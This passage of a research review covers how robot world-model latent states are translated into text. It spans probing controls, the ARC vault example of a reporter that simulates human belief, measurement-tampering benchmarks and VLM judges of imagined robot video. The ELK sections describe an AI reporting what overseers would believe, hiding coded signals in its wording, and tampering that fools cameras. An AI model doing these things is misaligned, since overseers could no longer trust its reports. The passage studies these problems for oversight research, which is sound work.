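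This makes a hidden answer less likely, but a different kind of decoder might still find one. The choice of decoder mattered for the contrastive agent. A network trained to draw an overhead map of the room did better with that agent's state than with the plain agent's. The state therefore contained more information about the layout, but the question decoder still couldn't name the objects.

In a second test, Das and colleagues checked whether the decoder had merely memorised combinations. They removed certain pairs, such as blue tables, from its training questions, but kept blue cars and green tables. When they asked for the shape of a blue object that was a table, the decoder did substantially better than chance with SimCore's state, though somewhat worse than on familiar pairs. It must therefore have learned something about blue and about tables separately. They treat this as circumstantial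 evidence that SimCore's state also represents the two separately. That caution seems right, because the separation could occur in the decoder.

The ranking of the agents also held in another simulator, DeepMind Lab, where a rectangular room contained six objects and the decoder had to name their colours. SimCore again came first, and the contrastive and plain agents scored about the same as each other. Das and colleagues had not retuned any settings.

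### Could the decoder have learned the task itself?

The attribution problem described earlier also applies here, because some or all of the decoder's accuracy may come from its own capacity to learn the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

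They proposed checking a probe's power by giving it a nonsense task of the same form. Their real task was to label words with 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo's vectors have no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

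selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because this probe could learn random labels almost as well as parts of speech, its 97.3% is weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar in any direct way. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the usual remedy for overly complex probes, didn't reliably help.

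Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a network with random weights, so control accuracy depends partly on the vectors and not only on the power of the probe. Control tasks nevertheless remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends them in November 2026.

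Das and colleagues ran no control task with random labels, but two of their results partly make up for its absence. First, the same decoder scored 72% on shapes with SimCore and 4% with the plain agent. Because the simulator randomises the room, no decoder could have reached SimCore's score by learning the questions alone. Second, the decoder scored above chance on pairs of shape and colour it had never seen. If the simulator had assigned a random word to each of the 500 combinations, a decoder could have memorised the words for the pairs it was trained on, but this would not have helped it with unseen pairs. The above-chance score therefore means that the decoder was doing more than looking up memorised entries.

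Neither result shows how much of the interpretation the decoder did. SimCore was trained to reproduce future images, so h may be more like a compressed photograph than a list of facts, with the decoder learning to recognise chairs in it. The gain from 1 to 12 decoding steps would be consistent with this. Translating h as "there is a red chair" would then be a true reading of what h contains, but might attribute to the agent a category that only the decoder has.

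### From one-word answers to sentences

Later work uses the same kind of supervision for longer descriptions. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) makes a modest extension by filling in a fixed list of statements from the hidden layers of OpenVLA, a robot model built on a language model. Probes on each of 33 layers predict whether each statement is true. The list has 224 statements about objects, such as whether one is on or behind another, and 12 about the action, such as whether the robot has grasped something. A template could turn the predictions into English, and an engineer could check each claim separately.

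DILLO, the system in *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026), generates free text instead. It leaves a robot's policy frozen and feeds the policy's latent state, along with the next few planned actions, to a small language model, which describes what will happen if the robot carries out the actions and gives a positive or negative verdict. A larger VLM wrote the reference descriptions for training. Its inputs were images of the executed actions, the exact positions of the gripper and objects, and whether the attempt succeeded.

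The robot can use the verdict to choose among five candidate plans. Across five groups of simulated household tasks, this raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 78.9%. A version trained to give only verdicts reached 72.2%, so learning to write the descriptions seems to have improved the verdicts.

To score the descriptions, Pappa and colleagues reduced each one to directions of movement and compared these with the simulator. On three tabletop tasks, the larger DILLO model matched 55 to 71% of the directions. They argue that the latent state predicts the outcome better than the current image does, because DILLO beat models that received the image. This argument is weak because DILLO had trained on the reference descriptions, while the other models had at most three examples and still did better than DILLO on one of the three tasks. On the household tasks, the paper reports identical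 figures for agreement with the simulator and agreement with the reference text, so it is unclear which they measure.

A more basic problem with reading DILLO's text as a description of the latent state is that the planned actions are also an input, so a phrase like "the gripper moves left and down" could come entirely from them. Pappa and colleagues did not remove the latent state, or swap in one from another episode, to see whether the text would change. Ten specialists rated the descriptions' accuracy at 3.62 out of 5 on average, but they compared the text with images from before and after the action, so their ratings only measure how well it matches the world.

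Pappa and colleagues say that DILLO predicts physical consequences and does not explain the agent's reasoning. But its output also attributes intent to the agent, as when it describes a gripper's movement toward a stove as "indicating intent to engage with the system for activating the stove". The VLM that wrote the training text had no access to the policy's latent state, so it could only have inferred such intentions from the scene and the task. DILLO learned to produce the same sort of remark, which without further tests is only a plausible interpretation.

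*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which translates imagined rollouts from DreamerV3. Somniloquy reads up to 16 latent states in sequence and writes an account of what the agent will do and how its surroundings will change. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's true states writes the training text. This text describes what actually happened, which is a problem when the agent is mistaken.

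To test the translator, they translated an imagined plan, had the agent execute it, and compared the translation with the program's account of what happened. The overlap was consistently high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen. But Crafter's map stayed the same within each training run, so the translator may have learned where some things were.

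Training with and without a stop-gradient produced about equally good translations. Without it, the translator's errors also reshaped the world model, which seemed to improve the agent's performance in the kitchen. The version with the stop-gradient is the relevant one for inspecting an existing agent.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the text tracks something in the latent states. Barker and Leonetti trained policies entirely inside a frozen world model and rewarded them for reaching imagined states whose translations mentioned a goal, such as going to the red key. The policies reached all four goals in the real grid world every time. If the translator had written about the red key regardless of the state, the policies would have had no useful signal. The grid was fixed and the goals were few, so the result may not extend to less predictable environments.

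When a Somniloquy translation doesn't match what happens, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the translator misread the plan or the world model predicted the wrong future. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) offers a way to separate the two, using a decoder that outputs physical quantities instead of text. The decoder is trained only on latent states computed from real observations, then frozen. It is then applied to two latent states for the same moment, one that the encoder computes from the real image and one that the world model predicted. Errors on the first come from the encoder or the decoder, and any additional error on the second is attributed to prediction. The method has little power when the two error rates are nearly equal. Predicted states may also differ from the decoder's training data, in which case some of the decoder's errors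 would be wrongly attributed to the world model.

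## The vault example: a translator that says what a human would believe

The simulator in the L-shaped room supplied the correct answer to every question, but no simulator does this for a real building or kitchen. People have to write the answers, usually after watching a video, which can mislead them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines what a translator might learn from such answers. The analysis is theoretical and involves no trained systems.

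### The vault and its reporter

In the example, a building with a camera and a lot of machinery protects a diamond. The owner doesn't know how to operate the machinery. An AI system operates it by searching over sequences of actions. For each candidate sequence, a network called the *predictor* takes in what the camera has shown so far and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best. The predictor is a world model with an image decoder, and the search works much like the planner in V-JEPA 2, with human approval in place of a goal photograph.

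Some sequences of commands lead to a good video because they stop a burglar. Others might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of the room in front of the lens. The videos can be identical, and the owner can't follow the commands well enough to tell the plans apart. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

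*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that the predictor's latent state must differ between plans that keep the diamond safe and plans in which it is stolen and a picture of it is placed in front of the camera. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for the picture. This argument requires a predictor that is accurate across many plans, because one that always forecast an unchanged room would sometimes get the video right without representing any picture.

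So they attach a translator, which they call the *reporter*, to the predictor's state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where a weaker AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and write down the answers. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

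This training could produce two different reporters. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables and the probabilities that describe how they depend on one another. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

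The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the diamond among the points and checks which of the person's places contains it. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's state, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The predictor's state is z, and the direct translator's answer is T(z). The actions and video contained in z are v(z), and a person's verdict on seeing them is H(v). The human simulator's answer is H(v(z)).

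1. Take a training scene that the predictor has forecast correctly. The label is H(v), because a person wrote it after watching the video.
2. If the person was right, H(v) is the truth. T(z) is also the truth, so both reporters match the label.
3. If every training scene is like this, both reporters have zero error, however many scenes there are. The score gives no reason to prefer either.
4. Now take a scene with a picture in front of the lens. T(z) is "no" and H(v) is "yes". If this scene had been in the training set, its label would have been "yes", and the direct translator would have lost points for being right.
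5. After training, the system searches for plans that get good videos and good answers. With a human simulator as the reporter, a plan that tampers convincingly gets both.

The table gives the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It extends a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original analysis.

| Scene | In the predictor's state | In fact | Direct translator | Human simulator |
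|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | There | There | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a picture of the room | Gone | Gone | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it by a trick that neither the predictor nor a viewer detects | There | Gone | Yes | Yes |

The direct translator gives faithful descriptions. The human simulator's answers are close to plausible glosses, but they do depend on the latent state, through the video. Pappa and colleagues could have swapped in a latent state from another episode to see whether DILLO's text changed. A human simulator would pass that test, because a different state usually means a different video. Detecting a human simulator requires two states with the same video but different facts behind it, like those in the first and third rows.

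### Belief, truth and judgement

The fourth row shows why a correct answer and a faithful one are different targets. A designer can train a translator towards what the agent believes, towards what is true, or towards what a person would judge to be true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give formal definitions of all three for an agent that answers questions about some variable Y:

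- An *honest* answer is the value of Y that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what it has observed.
- A *truthful* answer is the actual value of Y.
- An *evaluation simulator* answers with the value that the evaluator thinks most probable. This is the human simulator, extended to evaluators that aren't people.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen for offside calls. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. A referee who repeats one of their wrong calls is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is sufficiently capable and has enough information. Present-day robots often don't meet those conditions.

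Simulator labels avoid the errors of human judgement, but they train the translator to report what is true, which can differ from what the agent believes. Suppose that in 100 training scenes a certain command went to the lock and the predictor's state represented the diamond as safe, but in 80 of them the diamond was gone. If the state also contains the command, the translator can learn that the diamond is usually gone when that command appears. Across these scenes, it scores 80 out of 100 if it answers "gone" and 20 if it answers "safe", which is what the state represents. Training therefore pushes the translator to correct the predictor's mistaken belief instead of reporting that belief.

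The question decoder of Das and colleagues and the Somniloquy translator both learned from labels of this kind. How much these labels distorted their output depends on whether the agents' errors followed a pattern. If the errors were random, a translator couldn't predict them, so its best guess would still be whatever the state represents.

Friedl and colleagues show that an agent rewarded for true answers does best by stating what it believes. That helps when an agent answers for itself, but a separate translator does best by stating its own beliefs, which may differ from the agent's.

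### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a method of training the reporter that would work whatever the predictor is like inside. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible predictor for which it would produce the wrong reporter. A single such case is enough to reject the proposal, even if the case is unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in practice.

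An obvious proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then writes down what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits one of them, but the viewer has thought of only three others and sees nothing wrong. Training then penalizes a reporter that imitates this viewer.

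But training could produce a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough viewer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would make no avoidable mistakes in training, but it would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows. Giving the operator AI assistants extends the range of attacks that people can label, but the predictor may still learn regularities that the assistants can't explain to anyone with reasonable effort.

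Another proposal keeps the labels and adds a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises

error + λ · complexity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This should favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary. However, the size of the human model depends on people, and the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor works in terms of atoms or fields, the entry for "diamond" may be very long. For a large enough predictor, the dictionary becomes more complex than the human model, and the penalty selects the human simulator.

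Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined people in this world see only coarse totals and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a fixed speed. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so the information it needs grows in proportion to the number of cells. The information needed to describe how the objects behave grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, simulating the people takes less information than translating for them.

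In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. A popular proposal was to reward the reporter for answers that are useful to another AI system, such as one that tries to guess the predictor's activations. The human simulator answers "yes" whether or not there is a picture in front of the lens, so its answers should help the other system less.

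The reporter could get around this by using its choice of words as a code. "It's there" and "the diamond is still there" mean the same to a person, but the reporter could use them to signal different things about the activations to the other system. Restricting the reporter to a few fixed answers would prevent this, but it could still put the code into its answers to questions that nobody can check against the video, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because when tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The Alignment Research Center considered this second counterexample a substantially stronger assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat. Natural language autoencoders are trained with a similar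 reward, so there is a similar risk that their descriptions will be coded.

If Christiano and colleagues had to deploy such a system with little preparation, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. That seems sensible, but it still needs at least one reporter that detects the tampering.

### Why training might find the direct translator anyway

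Many researchers expect the problem to be milder in practice. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. They also describe a hope that people will only need to train weaker systems, whose work can still be split into pieces that people understand, and that these systems will help solve the problem for stronger ones. Paul Christiano put the chance that a method with a worst-case guarantee exists at about 50%.

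The Alignment Research Center argues that a translator that is honest early in training may not stay honest. It says machine-learning researchers commonly expect that it will, because direct translation is easy to learn while the predictor is simple. As the predictor grows, they reason, the translator needs only small updates to keep translating, whereas switching to human simulation would take a large one. But the predictor may at some point develop a second way of forecasting, which the translator has not learned to translate. The smallest update might then be to keep translating the old part and simulate a human for the new one.

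Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, give a version of the optimistic argument based on simplicity. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simpler patterns first, and the truth may be simpler than the truth mixed with human errors. In 2023 experiments that the paper cites, a strong language model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of the weaker model's errors but copied others. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the hardest to remove.

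The simplicity argument looks strongest for a small translator attached to a simple agent. The question decoder in the L-shaped room had no prior knowledge of people, so it would have had to learn human judgement from scratch. A translator built on a language model already knows a lot about what people say, so simulating a human may well be easier for it from the start than learning an unfamiliar vector code.

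### Experiments from 2023 to 2026

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts out containing a diamond object, and code belonging to a robber and a protector then changes the list. Three checks print the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents. In one example of tampering, the robber removes the diamond, a rock left in the list passes the hardness check, and altered code fakes the results of the other two checks.

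A language model learns to predict the checks. The task is then to turn it into a detector that distinguishes real diamonds from faked ones, without labels for the cases where tampering may have occurred. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks always agree with the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which fake all three checks. The task is easy with the true labels, so the language model can represent the difference. The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried without those labels beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but didn't reach the maximum. Naive training can produce a detector of whether all the checks pass, which is the counterpart of a human simulator.

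*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports a more encouraging experiment. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats it on recurrent networks, the experimenters trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts without Bob. On those prompts the model's answer matched the truth, so a probe could have learned to track either. The 2023 paper reports that the probes still tracked the truth on prompts with Bob, where the model's own answers were wrong. Probes trained only on easy questions did slightly worse on hard ones, but still recovered the truth to a significant extent.

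This is evidence that a simple reader can learn to report the truth even when its training data are also consistent with reporting something else. Here, though, the alternative was the model's own output rather than a human's mistaken belief. The researchers also knew the right answers to the hard questions, which the vault's owner would not.

Harris and colleagues instead told the model how reliable its evaluator was. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each training prompt included the evaluator's level of suggestibility, which was always moderate or high. After training, they tested the model with a stated suggestibility of 0%, which it had never seen. It wrongly agreed with the user at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these statements and 47.6% for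 one trained with shuffled statements. Three of the nine training runs didn't show the effect.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center considered labelling data by the quality of the evaluator. It objected that the model might learn how the labels vary across the evaluators it has seen, and then behave badly for an evaluator that could never have produced any data. The addition experiment shows that extrapolation can work when the evaluator has one known fault, but it tested the model's answers, not translations of its latent states. In the vault example, nobody can identify the human evaluators' fault if it is a gap in human knowledge.

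The theory has become more precise since 2021, but it hasn't solved the problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the agent may still be an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others. This second theorem establishes only that the outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It doesn't apply to training methods that select between equally successful networks based on, for example, how the networks compute their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

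They propose no solution, and they assume that the agent and the people describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues regard finding the match between two different sets of variables as a central part of the problem, and for a robot's latent state that match isn't given in advance.

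## Captioning the decoded video of an imagined future

When a world model has an image decoder, the simplest way to describe an imagined rollout in words is to decode it into video and have a VLM caption the video. In the notation of the vault example, the decoder turns the latent state z into the video v(z), and the VLM stands in for the person who watches it and reaches a verdict, H(v(z)). The pipeline is therefore a human simulator by design, and if two latent states decode to the same video, no VLM can tell them apart. This may matter little for a robot picking up a mug, since most of what an engineer wants to know about a grasp would be visible in the video. Even then, an accurate caption depends on the decoder producing the right video and the VLM interpreting it correctly.

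### From latent states to a verdict

After the image decoder turns a rollout's predicted states into video frames, a program sends some of the frames to a VLM with a question, and the VLM answers in text. The question is usually whether the robot completed its task. *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to give two or three sentences of reasoning and then a score of 0 or 1. Most published measurements therefore cover the VLM's verdicts rather than its descriptions. They are still a useful guide to the descriptions, because a VLM that can't tell whether the gripper is holding the mug can't reliably write a true sentence about it. But they probably overstate the descriptions' accuracy somewhat, since a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation.

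The prompt can also influence the VLM's answer. It normally includes the robot's instruction, which tells the VLM what is supposed to happen before it sees a frame. The *World-Gymnast* prompt adds that the video may contain artifacts. This is sensible for grading a policy, but it also encourages the VLM to dismiss oddities as artifacts, when some of them may come from the latent state.

### One grasp through both steps

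The less a latent state contains, the more the decoder has to invent. With a state as compact as *LePlanner*'s, it has to fill in most of the picture based on how such scenes usually looked in its training data. The decoder can also leave out small details, such as a narrow gap between a finger and a handle, because decoders commonly learn by reproducing pixels and omitting so few of them barely increases the training error. If the state contains an estimate of the mug's weight, the video can't show it.

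Suppose the cup robot's world model imagines a handle grasp that fails. In the final latent state, the fingers have closed 10 millimetres short of the handle. The decoder draws a view 320 pixels wide that covers a metre of table, so the gap is about 3 pixels wide. Now take 100 rollouts that all end in this near miss. (The numbers are invented.) In 80 of them the decoder draws the gap. In the other 20 it draws the fingers touching the handle, because hands that came this close in its training video nearly always made contact. The VLM then writes either that the gripper missed the handle or that it holds it:

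| | Caption: missed | Caption: holds |
|---|---|---|
| Frames show a gap (80) | 60, true of the frames and the state | 20, true of neither |
| Frames show contact (20) | 1, true of the state only | 19, true of the frames only |

Of the 100 captions, 79 describe the frames correctly. Only 61 describe the latent state correctly, including one in which two errors cancelled out. With a perfect VLM, all 100 captions would be correct about the frames, but only 80 would be correct about the latent state. Correcting the other 20 would require a better decoder.

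### GPT-4o as a judge of imagined robots

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this pipeline to rank eight robot policies without running a robot. Each test starts with real camera images from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on physical robots. The policy chooses an action, a video world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to those frames. This loop repeats until there are 30 seconds of video. GPT-4o receives one frame per second in two batches of 15, along with the instruction and a set of scoring rules. For each batch it returns a score from 0 to 5 and a brief explanation, and the higher of the two scores counts.

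The rules are meant to separate the policy's mistakes from the world model's. If the robot reaches the right object and the object then dissolves, the policy gets partial credit. GPT-4o must judge progress from two fixed cameras and use the wrist camera only to spot errors in the generated video, which are most common in that view. When the wrist view also counted towards success, the rank correlation with the real benchmark fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Some scores are still ambiguous. A 4 can mean that the robot nearly succeeded or that the video broke down after contact, and a reader could tell which only from the explanation. The reported agreement is for the scores, not the explanations.

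Over 4,186 rollouts, the policies' scores correlated with the real leaderboard at r = 0.989, or 0.944 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. This is strong evidence that the pipeline can rank policies, but much weaker evidence that any single description is accurate. Each policy's score averages roughly 500 rollouts, so many individual errors cancel out. Correlation also stays the same if a judge adds a fixed amount to every score, and GPT-4o did something close to that. When Jeon and colleagues compared about 100 rollouts by hand, its scores averaged about one point higher than people's. It sometimes gave a 4 or a 5 to a video in which the scene had hardly changed and described a success that the frames contradicted, which is a confabulation in the sense defined earlier.

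### Optimistic videos

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on its imagined attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping peanuts and opening a book. A VLM picked out the successful attempts for the arm to learn from. They measured errors in the video separately from errors in the VLM's verdicts.

To test the video, they replayed recorded actions in the world model and compared the outcomes of 50 clips involving contact with the real outcomes, which were 30 successes and 20 failures. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, many of them failures, the model showed only one failure as a success.

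The VLM judge, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, was tested on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. When it answered with a direct yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes, so it judged 25 of the 40 correctly. It accepted far fewer failures when "yes" had to have a probability above 0.8. The samples are small, but they suggest that once the world model had trained on enough failures, the VLM was the weaker part of the pipeline.

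The robot's average success rate still rose from 46% to 87% in two rounds, compared with 75% for a version that learned only from successful real attempts. Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts because it uses hundreds of trajectories, but an engineer who reads one caption to learn about one plan has no other trajectories to offset an error.

Imagined video also looks too successful when people judge it, so the VLM can't be the only cause. For *DreamTrue* (2026), annotators watched imagined versions of 240 action sequences. The baseline world models often showed a completed task where the grasp had failed, and the estimated success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. Its own model, trained to follow the actions more closely, reduced this error to 7.1 points. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) also scored rollouts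 by hand and counted any progress without contact as a failure. Their policies still succeeded more often in imagination than in the simulator.

Unfamiliar actions seem to make this worse. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) added random noise to a policy's movements. The noisy policy succeeded in 9% of trials in a conventional simulator but 50% in the world model, as judged by GPT-4o. Without noise, the world model's estimates were too low, at 69% instead of 91% on one group of tasks. Someone investigating strange behaviour would be captioning the kind of rollout that the world model handles worst. *PiL-World* (2026) has people mark where the first obvious hallucination appears in each rollout, which would at least show how much of the video is worth captioning.

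A caption can faithfully report a mistaken prediction, so these errors may not be errors of translation. The studies compare the decoded video with what really happened, so they can't show whether the decoder changed the prediction. In *RoboWorld* the decoder probably changes little, because each predicted state is a compressed form of four video frames. Changes made by the decoder are likely to be a more serious problem for compact states like those in *LePlanner*.

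The world model in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) outputs a predicted reward alongside the frames, which allows a partial check on whether these outputs represent the model's prediction accurately. If the reward indicates failure while the frames show success, at least one of them misrepresents the prediction. The paper reports that judgments of success or failure based on the reward were highly consistent with those based on the final frames.

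### How well VLMs read robot video

A larger test, on recorded attempts without any world model, shows how much of the difficulty lies in the VLM. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, 12 real and two simulated, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

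The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. More reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. This is a problem for captions of grasps, where contact is often what a reader most wants to know about.

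Part of the difficulty is that the decisive region may fill only a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had Gemini choose the relevant region without knowing the outcome, then judge a video cropped to it. This raised its average by 2.3 points, and by almost 11 points on one simulated source. On the assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

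Accuracy also depends heavily on where the video comes from. Navasardyan and colleagues note that GPT-4o had scored 0.89 on recordings from a single dataset before Quevedo and colleagues used it on generated rollouts. It averaged 0.69 on *FailBench*. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% for a VLM fine-tuned on more than 52,000 episode records, but the 268 test episodes all came from one model of robot. On *FailBench*, all five specialised models that could be compared with their general base models did worse than them.

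VLMs can also err towards reporting failure. *OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a world model for several kinds of robot, tested GPT-5 on 100 real clips and found that it correctly identified 45 of 50 failures but only 33 of 50 successes. A correction designed for one VLM judge may therefore make another less accurate.

Generated video is also hard to caption because objects in it can melt, vanish or pass through each other. *GTASA* (2026) tested leading VLMs on 94 videos, of which people had rated 45 valid and 49 invalid. The VLMs judged validity correctly about 56% of the time. When asked to describe a video, they tended to leave out the inconsistencies and describe the scene as if it made sense. The videos were not robot rollouts, but the result is relevant to captioning them. If a mug dissolves in the gripper because the world model can't predict what happens after contact, the caption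 "the robot lifts the mug" omits the one visible sign of that failure.

Fine-tuning on generated robot video may help. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) presents a version of Qwen3-VL that scores rollouts and writes reasons for its scores. On more than 5,000 videos, its scores matched human scores 88% of the time, though agreement corrected for chance was lower, at 0.73. These figures don't cover the written reasons, which could be less accurate.

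A model may also caption a video correctly without using the frames. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier work in which VLMs confidently, and often correctly, answered questions about images they had not been given. Das and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by testing an agent that received only blank pictures. The same control would work here. An engineer could keep the instruction unchanged, caption blank frames or frames from a different rollout, and trust only the details in the original caption that disappear from the new ones.

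### Pictures the agent never used

Even a perfect caption of a perfectly decoded video may have little to do with why the agent acted. The planners in *V-JEPA 2* and *LePlanner* compare vectors, and video is decoded only for people to view. Suppose such a planner chooses the lip grasp over the handle grasp because its final state lies slightly closer to the goal vector. If the decoder draws the two final scenes almost identically, the captions will also be almost identical, and neither will mention the difference that determined the choice. Or the decoder may show the mug tilting in one scene, and the VLM may write that the robot avoided a spill, although the tilt barely affected the distance to the goal. A sharper decoder won't necessarily prevent these errors. *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that good pixel reconstruction doesn't always go with good planning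 decisions.

In other systems, the generated frames affect behaviour. The policies in *RoboWorld* act on them, so a caption describes the policy's input. It doesn't describe what the policy expected, because the world model replaces the robot's surroundings and isn't part of the policy. Alzayer and colleagues also let the VLM help choose the action. A policy proposes ten action sequences, the world model turns each into video, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rates the videos for success and physical realism. The robot carries out the highest-rated sequence, and it succeeds more often as the number of candidates grows. Both the frames and the VLM's ratings help cause the action, so a caption could be faithful in the stronger sense. *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also chooses plans partly by their imagined video, but it scores them with a ranking network.

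*RxBrain* (2026), a Tencent model that alternates between written reasoning and generated pictures, feeds each picture back through its visual encoder before planning the next step. Altering a picture should therefore change the rest of the plan, whereas altering a decoded picture in *V-JEPA 2* would change only the caption.

### Why use it anyway

The method needs no labelled latent states and no new training, and it works with any world model that can produce video. The VLM can caption the video freely and answer questions that no one anticipated. An engineer can check the captions against the same frames and ask follow-up questions. This may be enough to spot a gross failure, such as an arm heading for the wrong object.

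Captioning also improves whenever someone releases a better VLM. On *FailBench*, three sizes of Qwen3-VL scored 0.53, 0.65 and 0.69, and the best model in that test dates from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Size alone isn't a reliable guide, though. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tests judges on 38 decisions about whether to keep an updated robot policy. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the true success test on 27 decisions, and a 32-billion-parameter one on 26. A small classifier fitted to the tasks matched it on 35.

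A better VLM cannot recover information that the decoder left out of the video. A translator that reads the latent states directly avoids this limit. Wu, Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches using a robot that has to decide how to pick up a guest's mug.

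## FOREWARN: narrating a robot's predicted latent states directly

FOREWARN, a system by Wu and colleagues, replaces the image-processing part of a vision-language model with a robot's world model, so the language model receives predicted latent states instead of an image. The language model then uses the text it generates from these states to choose which of several plans the robot carries out.

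### From camera image to narration

The robot is a Franka arm with one camera on its hand and another facing it. Its policy learned each task from 100 demonstrations by a person operating the arm. For the cup, half of the demonstrations grasp the handle and half grasp the rim, touching the inner surface. The policy generates a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so it can propose a different plan each time it runs. FOREWARN samples 100 plans, sorts them into six groups of similar movements and averages each group to get six candidates. It then narrates each candidate:

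1. The world model, DreamerV3, encodes the current camera images and predicts 64 latent states, one for each action in the plan. Each state has 544 numbers. DreamerV3 can predict a range of possible futures, but FOREWARN uses only the most likely one.
2. FOREWARN keeps 16 of the 64 states, because neighbouring states are nearly the same.
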